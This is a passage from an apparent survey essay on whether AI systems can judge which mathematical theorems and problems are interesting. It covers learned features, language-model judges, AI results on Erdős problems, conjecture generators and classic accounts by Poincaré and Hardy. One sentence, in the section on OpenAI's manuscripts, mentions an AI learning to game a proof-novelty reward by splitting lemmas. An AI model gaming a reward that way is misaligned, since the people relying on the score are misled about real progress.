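| Use by later results | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features except later use | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as the combination. Later use is the weakest predictor in the table, and adding it to the other features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. One of the measures of use is based on Bengio and Malkin's proposal to value a theorem for shortening other proofs. So an agent doesn't seem to need to wait to see how useful a theorem becomes before guessing whether mathematicians will single it out.

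These scores are good but not good enough to replace a reader. An AUROC of 0.783 means that a marked theorem ranks, on average, below 21.7% of the unmarked ones. In a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, a reader working down the ranking would go through an average of 2,170 of them before reaching a given marked theorem.

### Language models as judges

*OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, introduced the practice of using a language model to judge what people would find interesting, in research on agents that keep learning new tasks. Lehman and Stanley had earlier proposed novelty search, but novelty alone can't identify which tasks are worthwhile. An agent can measure whether it is able to learn a task, but there are endless learnable tasks that nobody would bother with, and no one had managed to put "worthwhile" into a formula. *OMNI* suggested that a model trained on vast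 amounts of human writing has already learned what people mean by the word, so the agent can query the model.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, applied this to tasks that a language model invents and writes as computer code. After generating a task, the system retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive and has a model judge whether the new one is interesting by comparison. This separate check is useful because the generating model can't take in the whole archive at once, and because judging an idea is often easier than having a good one. Researchers similarly search the literature after thinking of something that seems new.

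As Gangloff points out, such systems rely on the model's judgment without comparing it with what people select. To make this comparison possible, he has Qwen2.5-32B rate how significant working mathematicians would consider a theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The model isn't given the theorem's name. Gangloff then averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a 3 a probability of 60% and a 4 a probability of 40%, the score is 3.4.

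Given only the statement, the judge does worse than the features on all three labels. This comparison favors the features, because many of them come from the proof. When Gangloff also gave the judge the proof, for a subset of about 24,000 theorems, the judge and the features were nearly tied on marked and named theorems, and the judge scored 0.045 higher on listed ones.

Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, meaning the theorems that mathematicians teach, survey and count as landmarks. Measuring a proof can't show that every undergraduate learns the theorem. He doubts that the judge is merely recalling famous statements, since it leads by about as much on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of landmarks. But undergraduate theorems must also appear very often in the text that language models learn from, so this doesn't rule out recall. The wording of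 the question may also contribute to the lead, since the judge is asked what mathematicians would think and the top rating is defined by fame.

A better test uses papers that can't have been in the judge's training data. Gangloff collected 1,418 papers from late 2025 and 2026, after the judge's release, and had the judge predict which of their results the authors had stated in the introduction. Its AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.674 on older papers in the same fields. So the judge doesn't need to have been trained on a paper to guess which results its authors would emphasise.

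In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested judges on problems instead of theorems. They recruited 63 people with some background in mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person rated ten of 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The problems were mostly from American school competitions or variants of competition problems. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

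The models' average ratings matched people's fairly well. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other can account for, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. But one of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", and a judge can improve the correlation somewhat just by recognising that such a problem is dull.

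The models matched the spread of people's ratings less well. Mishra and colleagues measured the average number of points each rating would have to move to turn one set of ratings for a problem into another. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points. The closest model, Mistral 7B, differed from people by 12.4, and most others by 15 to 22, even though the researchers asked each model 20 times. Combining four models' answers reduced the difference to 9.07. A single judge may therefore get the average right and still miss that some people find a problem interesting and others don't.

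The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The squared correlation between the two was 0.9 or higher for the models trained to reason at length, compared with an average of 0.47 for individual people. People's ratings may be noisier, which would explain part of the gap. But a system that relies on these models to judge interest will tend to select hard problems, much as Minimo favours conjectures it can barely prove.

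Mishra and colleagues surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about past Olympiad problems, and the contestants gave some reasons why a problem's interest can differ from its difficulty. Their most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were that the statement was simple and elegant, and that the solution was elegant and didn't require sophisticated theorems. When language models rated how important such reasons were, most gave the same one or two ratings every time, whereas the contestants' ratings covered the whole scale.

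The most important result for automated discovery concerns problems written by language models. Three models produced 90 competition problems, and after removing the faulty ones, Mishra and colleagues showed a selection to 30 new people without revealing where the problems came from. People found many of them engaging, with average ratings of about 60 for each model. But the models used as judges barely predicted which ones people would prefer. The best correlation was 0.336, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. The models that had best matched people's ratings of the original problems did no better than the others here.

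A system that generates its own candidates and then judges them is in this position. But the study was a small pilot using models from 2025 or earlier. Gangloff's judges are older, from 2024, so current models might do better at both tasks.

### How much taste mathematicians share

If every group of mathematicians valued different things, an agent would have to learn a separate criterion for each. Gangloff tested this by fitting one shared set of weights to all three Mathlib labels, plus a small adjustment for each label. For marked theorems, the shared weights alone give an AUROC of 0.758, and the adjustment raises it to 0.783. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of the signal that survives without the adjustment is

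(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 91%

The same calculation gives 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

The shared weights favour a theorem whose proof is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results and draws on several subfields. They also favour theorems that differ from earlier ones. They count against a theorem if its statement is hard for a general-purpose language model to predict. This doesn't fit well with Conway's advice, which HR followed, that a good conjecture should be outrageous, but unpredictable wording is different from a surprising claim. A clumsy technical lemma is hard to predict word by word even when its claim is unsurprising, and an astonishing claim can be written with familiar words in a familiar order.

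Gangloff expected that algebraists and probabilists, for example, might have different tastes. But when he fitted separate weights for each subfield, they predicted its selections slightly worse than the common weights did. This suggests that any differences in taste are too small to detect with these features. It doesn't prove that subfields have identical tastes, because the separate weights are based on less data and are therefore noisier.

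Authors have some stable taste of their own, but knowing it improves the predictions very little. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, split each author's papers in half, and estimated from each half how the author's weights differed from everyone else's. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the author's main field.

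This agreement is consistent with the wide spread of individual ratings that Mishra and colleagues found. Gangloff's evaluators in Mathlib are groups whose members review and correct each other's choices. A group's documentation or list of famous theorems probably shows what its members agree on and omits many of their disagreements.

The shared weights also work to some extent outside Mathlib. Metamath is an older proof assistant with a different logic and different contributors. On its list of 100 famous theorems, weights from Mathlib gave an AUROC of 0.769, almost as good as the 0.778 from weights fitted to Metamath itself. This mainly shows that famous theorems have deep and relatively long proofs in both systems. It is not an independent test of taste, because both communities use the same list.

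The same weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, on Metamath theorems with names that don't refer to a person. Most of these theorems are elementary rules such as the commutative law. People name them because they often need to mention them, and their proofs are neither deep nor long.

### Where the learned weights fail

Mathlib is an unusually convenient place to learn taste because a computer can identify everything a proof depends on. Most mathematicians publish ordinary papers, where they may write "by a standard argument" without specifying which one. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians share papers before publication, and tried to predict which results the authors had stated in the introduction. Predictions from features of the statement had an AUROC of 0.529, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.674 to 0.800 from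 statement features alone in Mathlib.

The papers are a harder test, partly because the dependencies are missing and partly because a main result competes with other results that the authors also thought worth stating as separate theorems or propositions, rather than with all the small lemmas in its subfield, as in Mathlib. Features of the proof did better, at 0.626, and the language-model judge did better than those, at 0.669. Incomplete files may also explain some of the weakness, since the features reached 0.590 on the newer papers, for which Gangloff had the full text.

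Definitions cause a deeper problem. Mathlib has about 43,000 definitions, and its documentation lists 2,735 of them as main definitions. The features available when somebody writes a definition predicted which ones were listed with an AUROC of only 0.609, and the judge scored 0.549. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems. The weights that worked for theorems were barely better than chance on definitions, at 0.522.

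Gangloff looked at 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used two years later. Once he accounted for how much people already used each definition, its form didn't improve the prediction. He suggests that an agent should keep a new definition provisionally, prove things with it, and judge it by the results. This is sensible, but an agent that invents thousands of definitions can't develop a theory around each one. That is a serious limitation, given how much definitions shorten proofs.

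Gangloff's third test is the closest to the situation of a discovery program, which often produces many versions of the same idea. One example is the theorem that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. A special case is that there is a prime larger than 1,000. A weaker version adds the needless condition that n is at least 10. A generalisation is that for every n and k there are at least k primes larger than n. All of these are true, and a textbook writer has to choose one.

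For each of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of these kinds, as well as trivial rewordings. He kept those a prover could prove, which usually left about six candidates including the original. He then ranked the candidates using weights fitted to other theorems and their variants. When the trivial rewordings were excluded, the weights ranked the original first in 62% of cases, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for guessing.

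Nearly all of this apparent success came from features that measure how predictable a statement is given the text before it in the file. When people write a file, they build up to the theorem they have in mind, so the preceding text reveals which version is coming. An agent choosing between its own variants has no such text.

Without these features, the weights chose the real theorem in only 33% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the candidates now include the trivial rewordings, which lower the success rate for guessing to 21%. On the same candidates, the weights had scored 55% with the leaked information.

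The remaining advantage over guessing probably came from habits of the language model that wrote the variants, rather than from what makes mathematicians prefer the original. Gangloff fitted the weights to all but one kind of variant and tested them on the kind he had left out. He also removed features that reveal how the language model had built the variant. In a choice between the real theorem and one variant, where guessing is right half the time, the weights ranked the real theorem above weaker versions in 55% of cases and above generalisations in 56%. They ranked it above special cases in only 16%, far worse than guessing.

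### Is a theorem interesting because people single it out?

All these scores measure agreement with what people put on lists, name or emphasise. A theorem can get that attention for reasons other than being interesting. Results by well-known authors attract more citations than equally good results by unknown ones. Theorems are usually named after whoever proved them first, even if somebody later finds a better version. Curricula include theorems that are easy to prove in class, and authors cite technical lemmas because they need them. Conversely, a beautiful result in a paper that hardly anyone reads may never get a name.

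Gangloff accepts these objections but thinks his measure is still reasonable. The distortions affect different labels, so a pattern that shows up in all three labels is unlikely to come from any single distortion. For instance, an author's fame may help a theorem get a name, but it doesn't decide what a Mathlib file lists as its main results. The features also contain no information about authors or dates, so fame mostly adds noise. Asking mathematicians directly, as a recent survey on geometric theorems did, would avoid some of these problems, but it covers fewer theorems and the results depend on the wording of the questions.

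Fashion is a harder case. Gangloff argues that it isn't a distortion, because when a field becomes fashionable, mathematicians really do find its theorems more interesting. This fits his definition of interest as relative to an evaluator at a particular time. But a measure fitted to mathematicians' choices can't show that they are wrong about what is interesting, so it won't satisfy someone who believes they can be.

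The features also predicted people's later choices, which one might not expect if they captured only reputation. Gangloff fitted weights to Mathlib's lists as they stood at four dates between January 2024 and July 2025, and used them to rank the theorems that weren't on the lists yet. The ones that people later added typically ranked higher than 87% to 89% of the others, and the judge did even better. However, many of the additions were classics such as Roth's theorem on arithmetic progressions, whose importance mathematicians had recognised long before anyone entered them in Mathlib. Predicting such additions is easier than predicting which new theorems will become famous.

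In a test on newer results, Gangloff used the features and the judge together to predict which results in a paper other authors would later cite by number, with an AUROC of 0.601. Predictions based only on whether the paper's authors had stated a result in the introduction, and whether they had called it a theorem or a lemma, did better, at 0.625. Combining all this information did best.

These tests also differ from automated discovery in the statements they cover. Mathlib contains only what its contributors thought worth formalising, so the weights separate highlights from other respectable mathematics. A search that starts from axioms mostly produces statements nobody would have submitted, like the tower of conjunctions built from "0 = 0". Gangloff's weights would raise the score of the top of that tower for the depth of the chain beneath it and lower it for being nearly identical to the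 level below, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. To find out, someone would have to fit the weights to examples of what mathematicians reject, and mathematicians rarely write those down.

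## Who chooses problems and results in current AI mathematics

Most of the AI systems that made news in mathematics in 2026 didn't have to judge which problems were interesting, because people gave them the problems. Producing a published result involves posing a problem, deciding what would count as a solution, checking the proposed solution and deciding whether to publish it, and people don't always do all four.

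### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n. A grid gives more pairs if neighbouring points are only 1/5 of a unit apart. A point in the middle then has 12 others exactly one unit away. Four of them are 5 steps away along a row or column, and eight are 3 steps one way and 4 steps the other (3² + 4² = 5²). Counting 12 for every point would count each pair twice, so a large grid of this kind has almost 6n pairs.

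With the right spacing, the number of pairs per point grows very slowly but without limit as the grid gets bigger. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

OpenAI announced a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of its nine authors. Erdős's grid amounts to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He stayed within this number system and used more and more primes to get more directions. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger number systems. This gives arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε)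 pairs exactly distance 1 apart, for some fixed ε > 0. In one explicit version, ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before the extra factor n^ε reached 2. Mathematicians value the result for settling a famous question rather than for the size of the improvement.

Erdős posed the problem and set the test of success, since by 1995 he was offering $500 for either a proof or a disproof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, included it in his top ten in April 2026. OpenAI says it ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and did not aim it at this one. The model produced the argument in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with OpenAI's Codex. Two OpenAI researchers asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof, others also checked and simplified it, and OpenAI decided to announce it.

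The model did make one important choice, which was to look for a counterexample. Arul Shankar read the text it produced while working and found that most of it was about this search. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample too, using larger number systems, but he kept their size (their degree) bounded. He thought of letting it grow, but believed that approach often fails and takes a lot of time.

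Another coauthor, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that experts like these would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they did on the model's proof. But before the model produced a proof, nobody had a particular reason to ask them. If she is right, people were held back by their choice of what to work on, not by a lack of ability. A later experiment fits this view. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another AI system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the researchers already knew that the problem had been solved when they picked it.

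Gowers suggests a way to measure how much guidance a solver needs. Suppose the shortest hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof take k bits, and the reconstruction then takes time t. The difficulty is something like

2^k + t

because a solver without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though Gowers would count it as more in this case because it was so unexpected. Ten bits allow only 1,024 possibilities, while 40 bits allow about a trillion. Gowers's impression is that this proof needs fairly short hints, and that an AI system can afford to try many unlikely ideas.

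When the hints are short, patience can partly replace good taste in choosing an approach. It helps less in choosing a problem, as the British Museum algorithm showed.

According to Litt, a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Many of these problems are Erdős's. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI has had its greatest successes in mathematics on Erdős problems.

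People also still had to decide how much the result mattered. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Bloom was impressed but slightly less enthusiastic. He thinks number theory now clearly has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, which the counterexample doesn't provide.

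### From ten results to 721 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems, so the company decided which results the public would see. It described all ten problems as of substantial interest to the mathematicians who work on them, according to the announcement as quoted by Human Progress. Another part of the announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, says that the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalized them. Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems the company had tried without success. Ten solutions would mean something very different if the company had tried 12 problems rather than 10,000.

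The October release was far larger. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, counts 721 manuscripts in 373 families, with Lean formalizations for about 42% of the main results. OpenAI's repository presents them as raw research data that may contain errors. The company had picked out ten results it considered important in August, but in October it left much more of the selection to readers, who also have to check whether the results without formalizations are correct.

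Mathematicians can't read hundreds of manuscripts quickly, so Nikolaou suggests sorting them by how far each proof is from known ones. This is difficult because the distance depends on what is compared. Euclid used simple arithmetic to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and Hillel Furstenberg proved it in 1955 with ideas from topology. The two proofs rely on different earlier results, so they are far apart by a measure that compares those results. But each proof can also be treated as a procedure that takes a finite list of primes and finds a prime missing from it. Given 3 and 5, both procedures return 2, the smallest prime factor of 3 × 5 + 1 = 16. They also agree on every other list that Nikolaou tried, so they are the same by a measure that compares what proofs compute.

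Measures of this kind are also bad at detecting an old trick in the proof of a new theorem. One of them compares two proofs by the share of results they both rely on, out of all the results that either relies on. In a small test in Lean, this share averaged 58% for two proofs of the same theorem and still 50% for proofs of different theorems, because most proofs in Mathlib use much of the same basic material. Nikolaou also warns that an AI system rewarded for distance from known proofs could learn to game the measure, for example by splitting lemmas into pieces, and Lenat had the same problem with H59.

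There is some evidence that AI systems also choose poorly within their proofs. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Intermediate claims make 40% of the proofs in these projects longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The AI-written proofs also achieve only 31% of the shortening possible from proving each repeated piece once, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Among proofs that don't call automatic proof methods, this gap narrows to 55% against 86%.

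This comparison may be a little unfair, because Mathlib's contributors revise their work so that others can reuse it. A mathematician's first draft might also contain many useless lemmas. But to build theories and not just finish proofs, an AI system will need to recognise which intermediate results are worth keeping.

Even OpenAI's most ambitious claims that autumn were about questions people had already posed. The claims Nikolaou lists include a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of a famous prize problem, and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain computations must take. Most of these claims were still awaiting independent verification in late November.

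### A list chosen by one mathematician

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." A fixed list of problems avoids this, because everyone can see which ones the systems failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents such a list for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems still open on his website, and these became 68 conjectures. He included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it.

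Bloom calls his choice "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7. They are a favourite subject of both Bloom and Erdős. Where Erdős's wording left several possible questions, Bloom chose the one he thought best captured the spirit of the problem.

Each conjecture also needed a statement in Lean. Volunteers and others had already written 50 of these for a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that each matched the original problem. After that, a program could check whether a submission proved or disproved the exact statement, so no one had to judge the answers.

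Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. In additional attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of these three was Erdős's problem number 1, which dates from 1931, when he was 18. Suppose we want n positive whole numbers such that no two different selections from them have the same sum. How small can the largest number be? The powers of 2 work, so for n = 4 we can use 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any positive fraction we choose, the largest number can be less than that fraction of 2^n when n is large enough. Bloom has written an informal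 explanation of the proof, but he and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested it.

Choosing the list carefully changes what a success means. Another group had earlier run an AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the public library, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Astra's rate was similar, at two out of 68, or 2.9%. But the 353 were whatever statements people had formalized by then, including parts and variants of problems. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

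Human selectors make mistakes as well. Epoch AI has a second list of open problems meant to interest mathematicians. According to *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose these problems and an editorial board decides whether each is at least "moderately interesting". In July 2026 Epoch removed a problem about hypergraphs because, in hindsight, it didn't meet that standard.

A test written in advance can also miss results that mathematicians would value. Suppose an AI system showed that one of Bloom's conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Mathematicians might well consider this the definitive result on Bloom's conjecture, but the system would earn no credit because it neither proved nor disproved that conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom also acknowledge that their list measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the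 right question is often the harder part of research.

### Systems that propose their own conjectures

Some AI systems propose their own conjectures, but simple filters eliminate most of them. Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*, describes a system by Chuharski and colleagues in which language models wrote conjectures about soluble groups, a type of algebraic structure, along with code for testing them. The models produced 792 conjectures, of which about 420 were distinct, and only 40 of those survived a search for counterexamples.

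Das reports that 55.48% of the conjectures were distinct, but 420 out of 792 is 53.0%. Either the percentage is wrong or the total was 757, which would give 55.48%. The discrepancy makes little difference to the overall result, since the 40 survivors are 5.1% of 792 and 5.3% of 757.

LeanConjecturer, by Onda and colleagues, gives a language model material from 40 Mathlib files and asks it for new theorem statements in Lean. It then removes those that aren't valid Lean and those that Lean's simple automatic methods can prove. Das reports that about 3,700 of more than 12,000 candidates were left. This filter would remove "0 = 0 and 0 = 0", but it sets a low standard. A dull statement passes if the automatic methods fail to prove it, and a false one might pass because they can't prove it.

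Das's own system, HypothesiX, combines GPT-5 with additional reasoning software and has produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers. Das presents one of its answers as progress towards the Birch test, which requires an AI system to discover, without human intervention, a concrete mathematical structure important enough to lead to new research. But a person chose the subject, the type of statement and the standard it should meet, by prompting the system for an inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes (primes that are two apart, like 11 and 13), and for "something simple yet non-trivial".

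HypothesiX responded by defining a new function that depends on a number Q. For Q = 6, it sorts primes by their remainder when divided by 6. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5, and every twin pair after 3 and 5 contains one prime of each kind, so the scarcer kind limits how many pairs there can be. Up to 100, there are 12 primes with remainder 5 and 11 with remainder 1. The function takes the smaller number, 11, and the actual number of twin pairs is 8. For larger Q, it does the same for each pair of groups whose remainders differ by 2, leaving out remainders that share a factor with Q, and adds up the results.

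HypothesiX then conjectured that, for every x of at least 7 and every Q that is a multiple of 6 without repeated prime factors, the number of twin prime pairs up to x is at most this function plus 2. Das found no exceptions up to a million for Q = 30 and Q = 210, and considers the conjecture almost as hard as the parity problem, one of the main obstacles to proving that there are infinitely many twin primes.

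However, the conjecture is false as stated. The twin pairs up to x = 13 are 3 and 5, 5 and 7, and 11 and 13. When Q = 2,310 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11), each pair contains a prime factor of Q, so the function leaves out all three and its value is 0. The conjecture would then allow only two pairs, but there are three. When Q is 30 or 210, only the first two pairs contain a prime factor of Q. The "plus 2" accounts for these, and the argument for Q = 6 covers all the others. The cases that Das tested are therefore easy to prove, and testing them further could not have revealed the problem.

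Das also proposes a score for how non-trivial a conjecture is, because experts can't examine every conjecture in depth. It starts from 18 well-known problems about primes, each rated from 1 to 10 on six features, such as how many equivalent versions it has and how many other results assume that it is true. The score depends on how far a conjecture is from the average of the 18. For a single feature, the distance is

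distance = |rating − average rating| / standard deviation

For six features, Das uses the Mahalanobis distance, which extends this formula and takes into account that some features tend to rise and fall together. A known conjecture's score is the share of the others that are no further from the average. Das sets the score of the Riemann hypothesis, which is rated 10 on all six features, to 1.

But distance from the average doesn't show whether a rating is high or low, so a conjecture could get a high score because its ratings are unusually low. On the first feature, for example, the average rating is about 7, so a conjecture with a 4 is as far from the average as the Riemann hypothesis with a 10. The method also has to estimate ratings for new conjectures, which nobody has rated yet. It bases these estimates on the ratings of the 18 known problems, giving more weight to problems with similar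 text, so an empty or false statement worded like the Riemann hypothesis could get similar ratings.

### Will AI systems choose the problems too?

Gangloff argues that AI's contributions to mathematics in 2026 all came within a relatively fixed conceptual framework and served a fixed objective. He cites Zahavy (2026) for the view that models have not yet mastered the leap to new, meaningful premises. Making that leap means starting from something puzzling and finding a new premise that would make sense of it, rather than deducing what follows from given premises.

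The unit distance proof fits this description fairly well, since Erdős posed the question and much of the number theory was already in the literature. HypothesiX is a partial counterexample because it introduced a new definition. It is only partial because the claim is about *meaningful* definitions, and new definitions are easy to produce, as the refactorable numbers showed.

On the other hand, solving a problem also involves choosing problems, because a solver has to decide which lemmas to try to prove. Litt says that finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder for him than proving them. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture made choices of this kind when it looked for a counterexample and turned to larger number systems. Shankar concludes that current models can have original and ingenious ideas. So AI systems already choose some of their own questions, but only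 to help answer a question someone gave them.

In a footnote to his comments in Alon and colleagues, Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He runs a research group on automatic theorem proving, so his guess deserves some weight, but he doesn't give an argument for it there. Experts have recently underestimated AI progress in mathematics, which supports his guess to some extent. Bloom, for example, expected AI to make some progress on at least a couple of his top ten problems eventually, but not within a month.

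Progress in solving problems is only weak evidence of progress in choosing them. A developer can train a model to prove theorems by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts a proof. There is no such check on whether a question was worth asking, and it can take mathematicians years to find out. A developer could reward a model for agreeing with mathematicians' past choices, but the model's criterion would then be derived from theirs, and it might learn to ask only the kinds of questions people already ask.

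Even a model that chose excellent problems wouldn't necessarily have motivation. Like the chess program, it might do nothing until someone started it.

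## How mathematicians judge what is worth pursuing

Mathematicians start work without being prompted. Several famous ones have tried to describe how they choose what to work on, and they tend to describe a feeling rather than a procedure.

### Poincaré's sieve

The best-known report is *L’Invention Mathématique*, a lecture by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré that became a chapter of his book *Science and Method* (1908). He recalled how he had discovered what he called Fuchsian functions almost thirty years earlier. The sine function repeats, since adding 360° to an angle doesn't change its sine. Fuchsian functions also repeat, but under a more complicated family of transformations, which move the points inside a disc.

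For fifteen days Poincaré tried to prove that no such functions existed. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had established that one class of these functions did exist. He next deliberately worked out how to write them as a ratio of two series, by analogy with functions he already knew.

Poincaré then went on a geological excursion and forgot about his mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realised that the transformations behind his Fuchsian functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry, in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180°. He felt certain of this, went on with a conversation, and checked the result at home. Later, after failing to answer some questions about whole numbers, he was walking on a cliff when he realised that they led to the same geometry.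 This showed him that there were more Fuchsian functions than he had known. He solved the last difficulty while walking down a street during his military service.

In Poincaré's explanation, the first period of conscious work seems fruitless but sets ideas in motion. The unconscious mind then combines them blindly and in great numbers. Almost all the combinations are dull and stay unconscious, but a few are harmonious enough to stir the mathematician's sense of beauty, which draws attention to them. The mathematician must then work consciously again to check the idea and develop it.

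He also argued that the useful combinations are precisely the most beautiful ones. He thought the facts most worth studying reveal an unsuspected connection between things people already knew, and so lead to a general law. In his view, we find an arrangement beautiful when we can take in the whole without losing the details, and such an arrangement also helps us foresee a law.

Even the unconscious mind can't try every combination of ideas. To explain what narrows the search, Poincaré compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. Conscious work unhooks some of them, and every new combination has to include at least one of these. Suppose a mathematician knows 1,000 ideas, which can form 499,500 pairs. If two weeks of work have unhooked ten ideas, only 9,945 pairs include at least one of them. On this account, choosing a problem and working on it would rule out 98% of the pairs before the mathematician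 judges any by their beauty.

The theory explains why good ideas can arrive suddenly, why they come only after hard work, and why mathematicians don't remember sifting through thousands of bad ones. But nobody can report on ideas that never became conscious, so introspection can't tell us whether Poincaré's mind made thousands of combinations and rejected most of them, or made only a few good ones. He considered the second possibility and admitted that he would hate to accept it, because it might make the unconscious mind superior to the conscious one. Sudden insights may also come because a rested mind works better, though he thought this less likely. People probably also remember sudden insights better when they turn out to be right. Poincaré called his views very hypothetical.

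His most interesting evidence is that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, as occasionally happened, it would almost always have been elegant if true. This supports the claim that ideas come to mind partly because they are beautiful, since a false idea can't have come to mind because it was true. It also means that feeling certain of an idea doesn't replace proving it. Poincaré's choice of problem was better than his first guess at the answer, since he spent those fifteen days trying to prove that his functions didn't exist.

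### Hardy's serious theorems

In *A Mathematician's Apology*, the English mathematician G. H. Hardy (1940) tried to describe what mathematicians recognise in a good theorem. He called a theorem *serious* if it contains significant ideas, and thought that a significant idea needs at least generality and depth. His two main examples were Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes and the theorem that √2 is not a fraction. He contrasted these with a fact he thought belonged in a puzzle column, that 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers above 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits (153 = 1 + 125 + 27).

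The proof that √2 is irrational shows what he meant by generality. Suppose √2 is a fraction a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is also even, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. The same argument works for √3 if "even" is replaced with "divisible by 3", and similarly for the square root of any other prime.

The fact about 153 depends on writing numbers in base ten. The cubes of five digits add up to at most 5 × 729 = 3,645, which is too small to be a five-digit number, and longer numbers fall short by even more. We can therefore prove the fact by checking every number up to 9,999, but this teaches us nothing about any other problem. According to the magazine Plus, Hardy wanted the ideas in a theorem and its proof to be useful in many parts of mathematics.

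Hardy found depth harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers, with irrational numbers in a deeper layer than whole numbers, so Pythagoras's theorem that √2 is irrational is deeper than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Deeper ideas are usually harder, but no mathematician finds Pythagoras's theorem difficult, and some superficial statements are very hard to prove. One of the features Gangloff measured, the length of the chain of results a theorem depends on, is a crude version of Hardy's layers.

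Hardy didn't count practical use as part of what makes mathematics serious. One of MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology* explains that he thought group theory differed from chess in its significance, not its applications. He also doubted that his analysis could replace experience, because recognising a significant idea takes years of familiarity with mathematics.

### Polanyi's argument for intellectual passions

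Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, went further and argued that science needs the feeling. In *On the Intellectual Passion in Scientific Research* (1958), an extract from his book *Personal Knowledge*, he observed that only a tiny fraction of knowable facts interest scientists. He thought scientists pick out these facts through their passions, and that inquiry without such passions would spread out into "a desert of trivialities".

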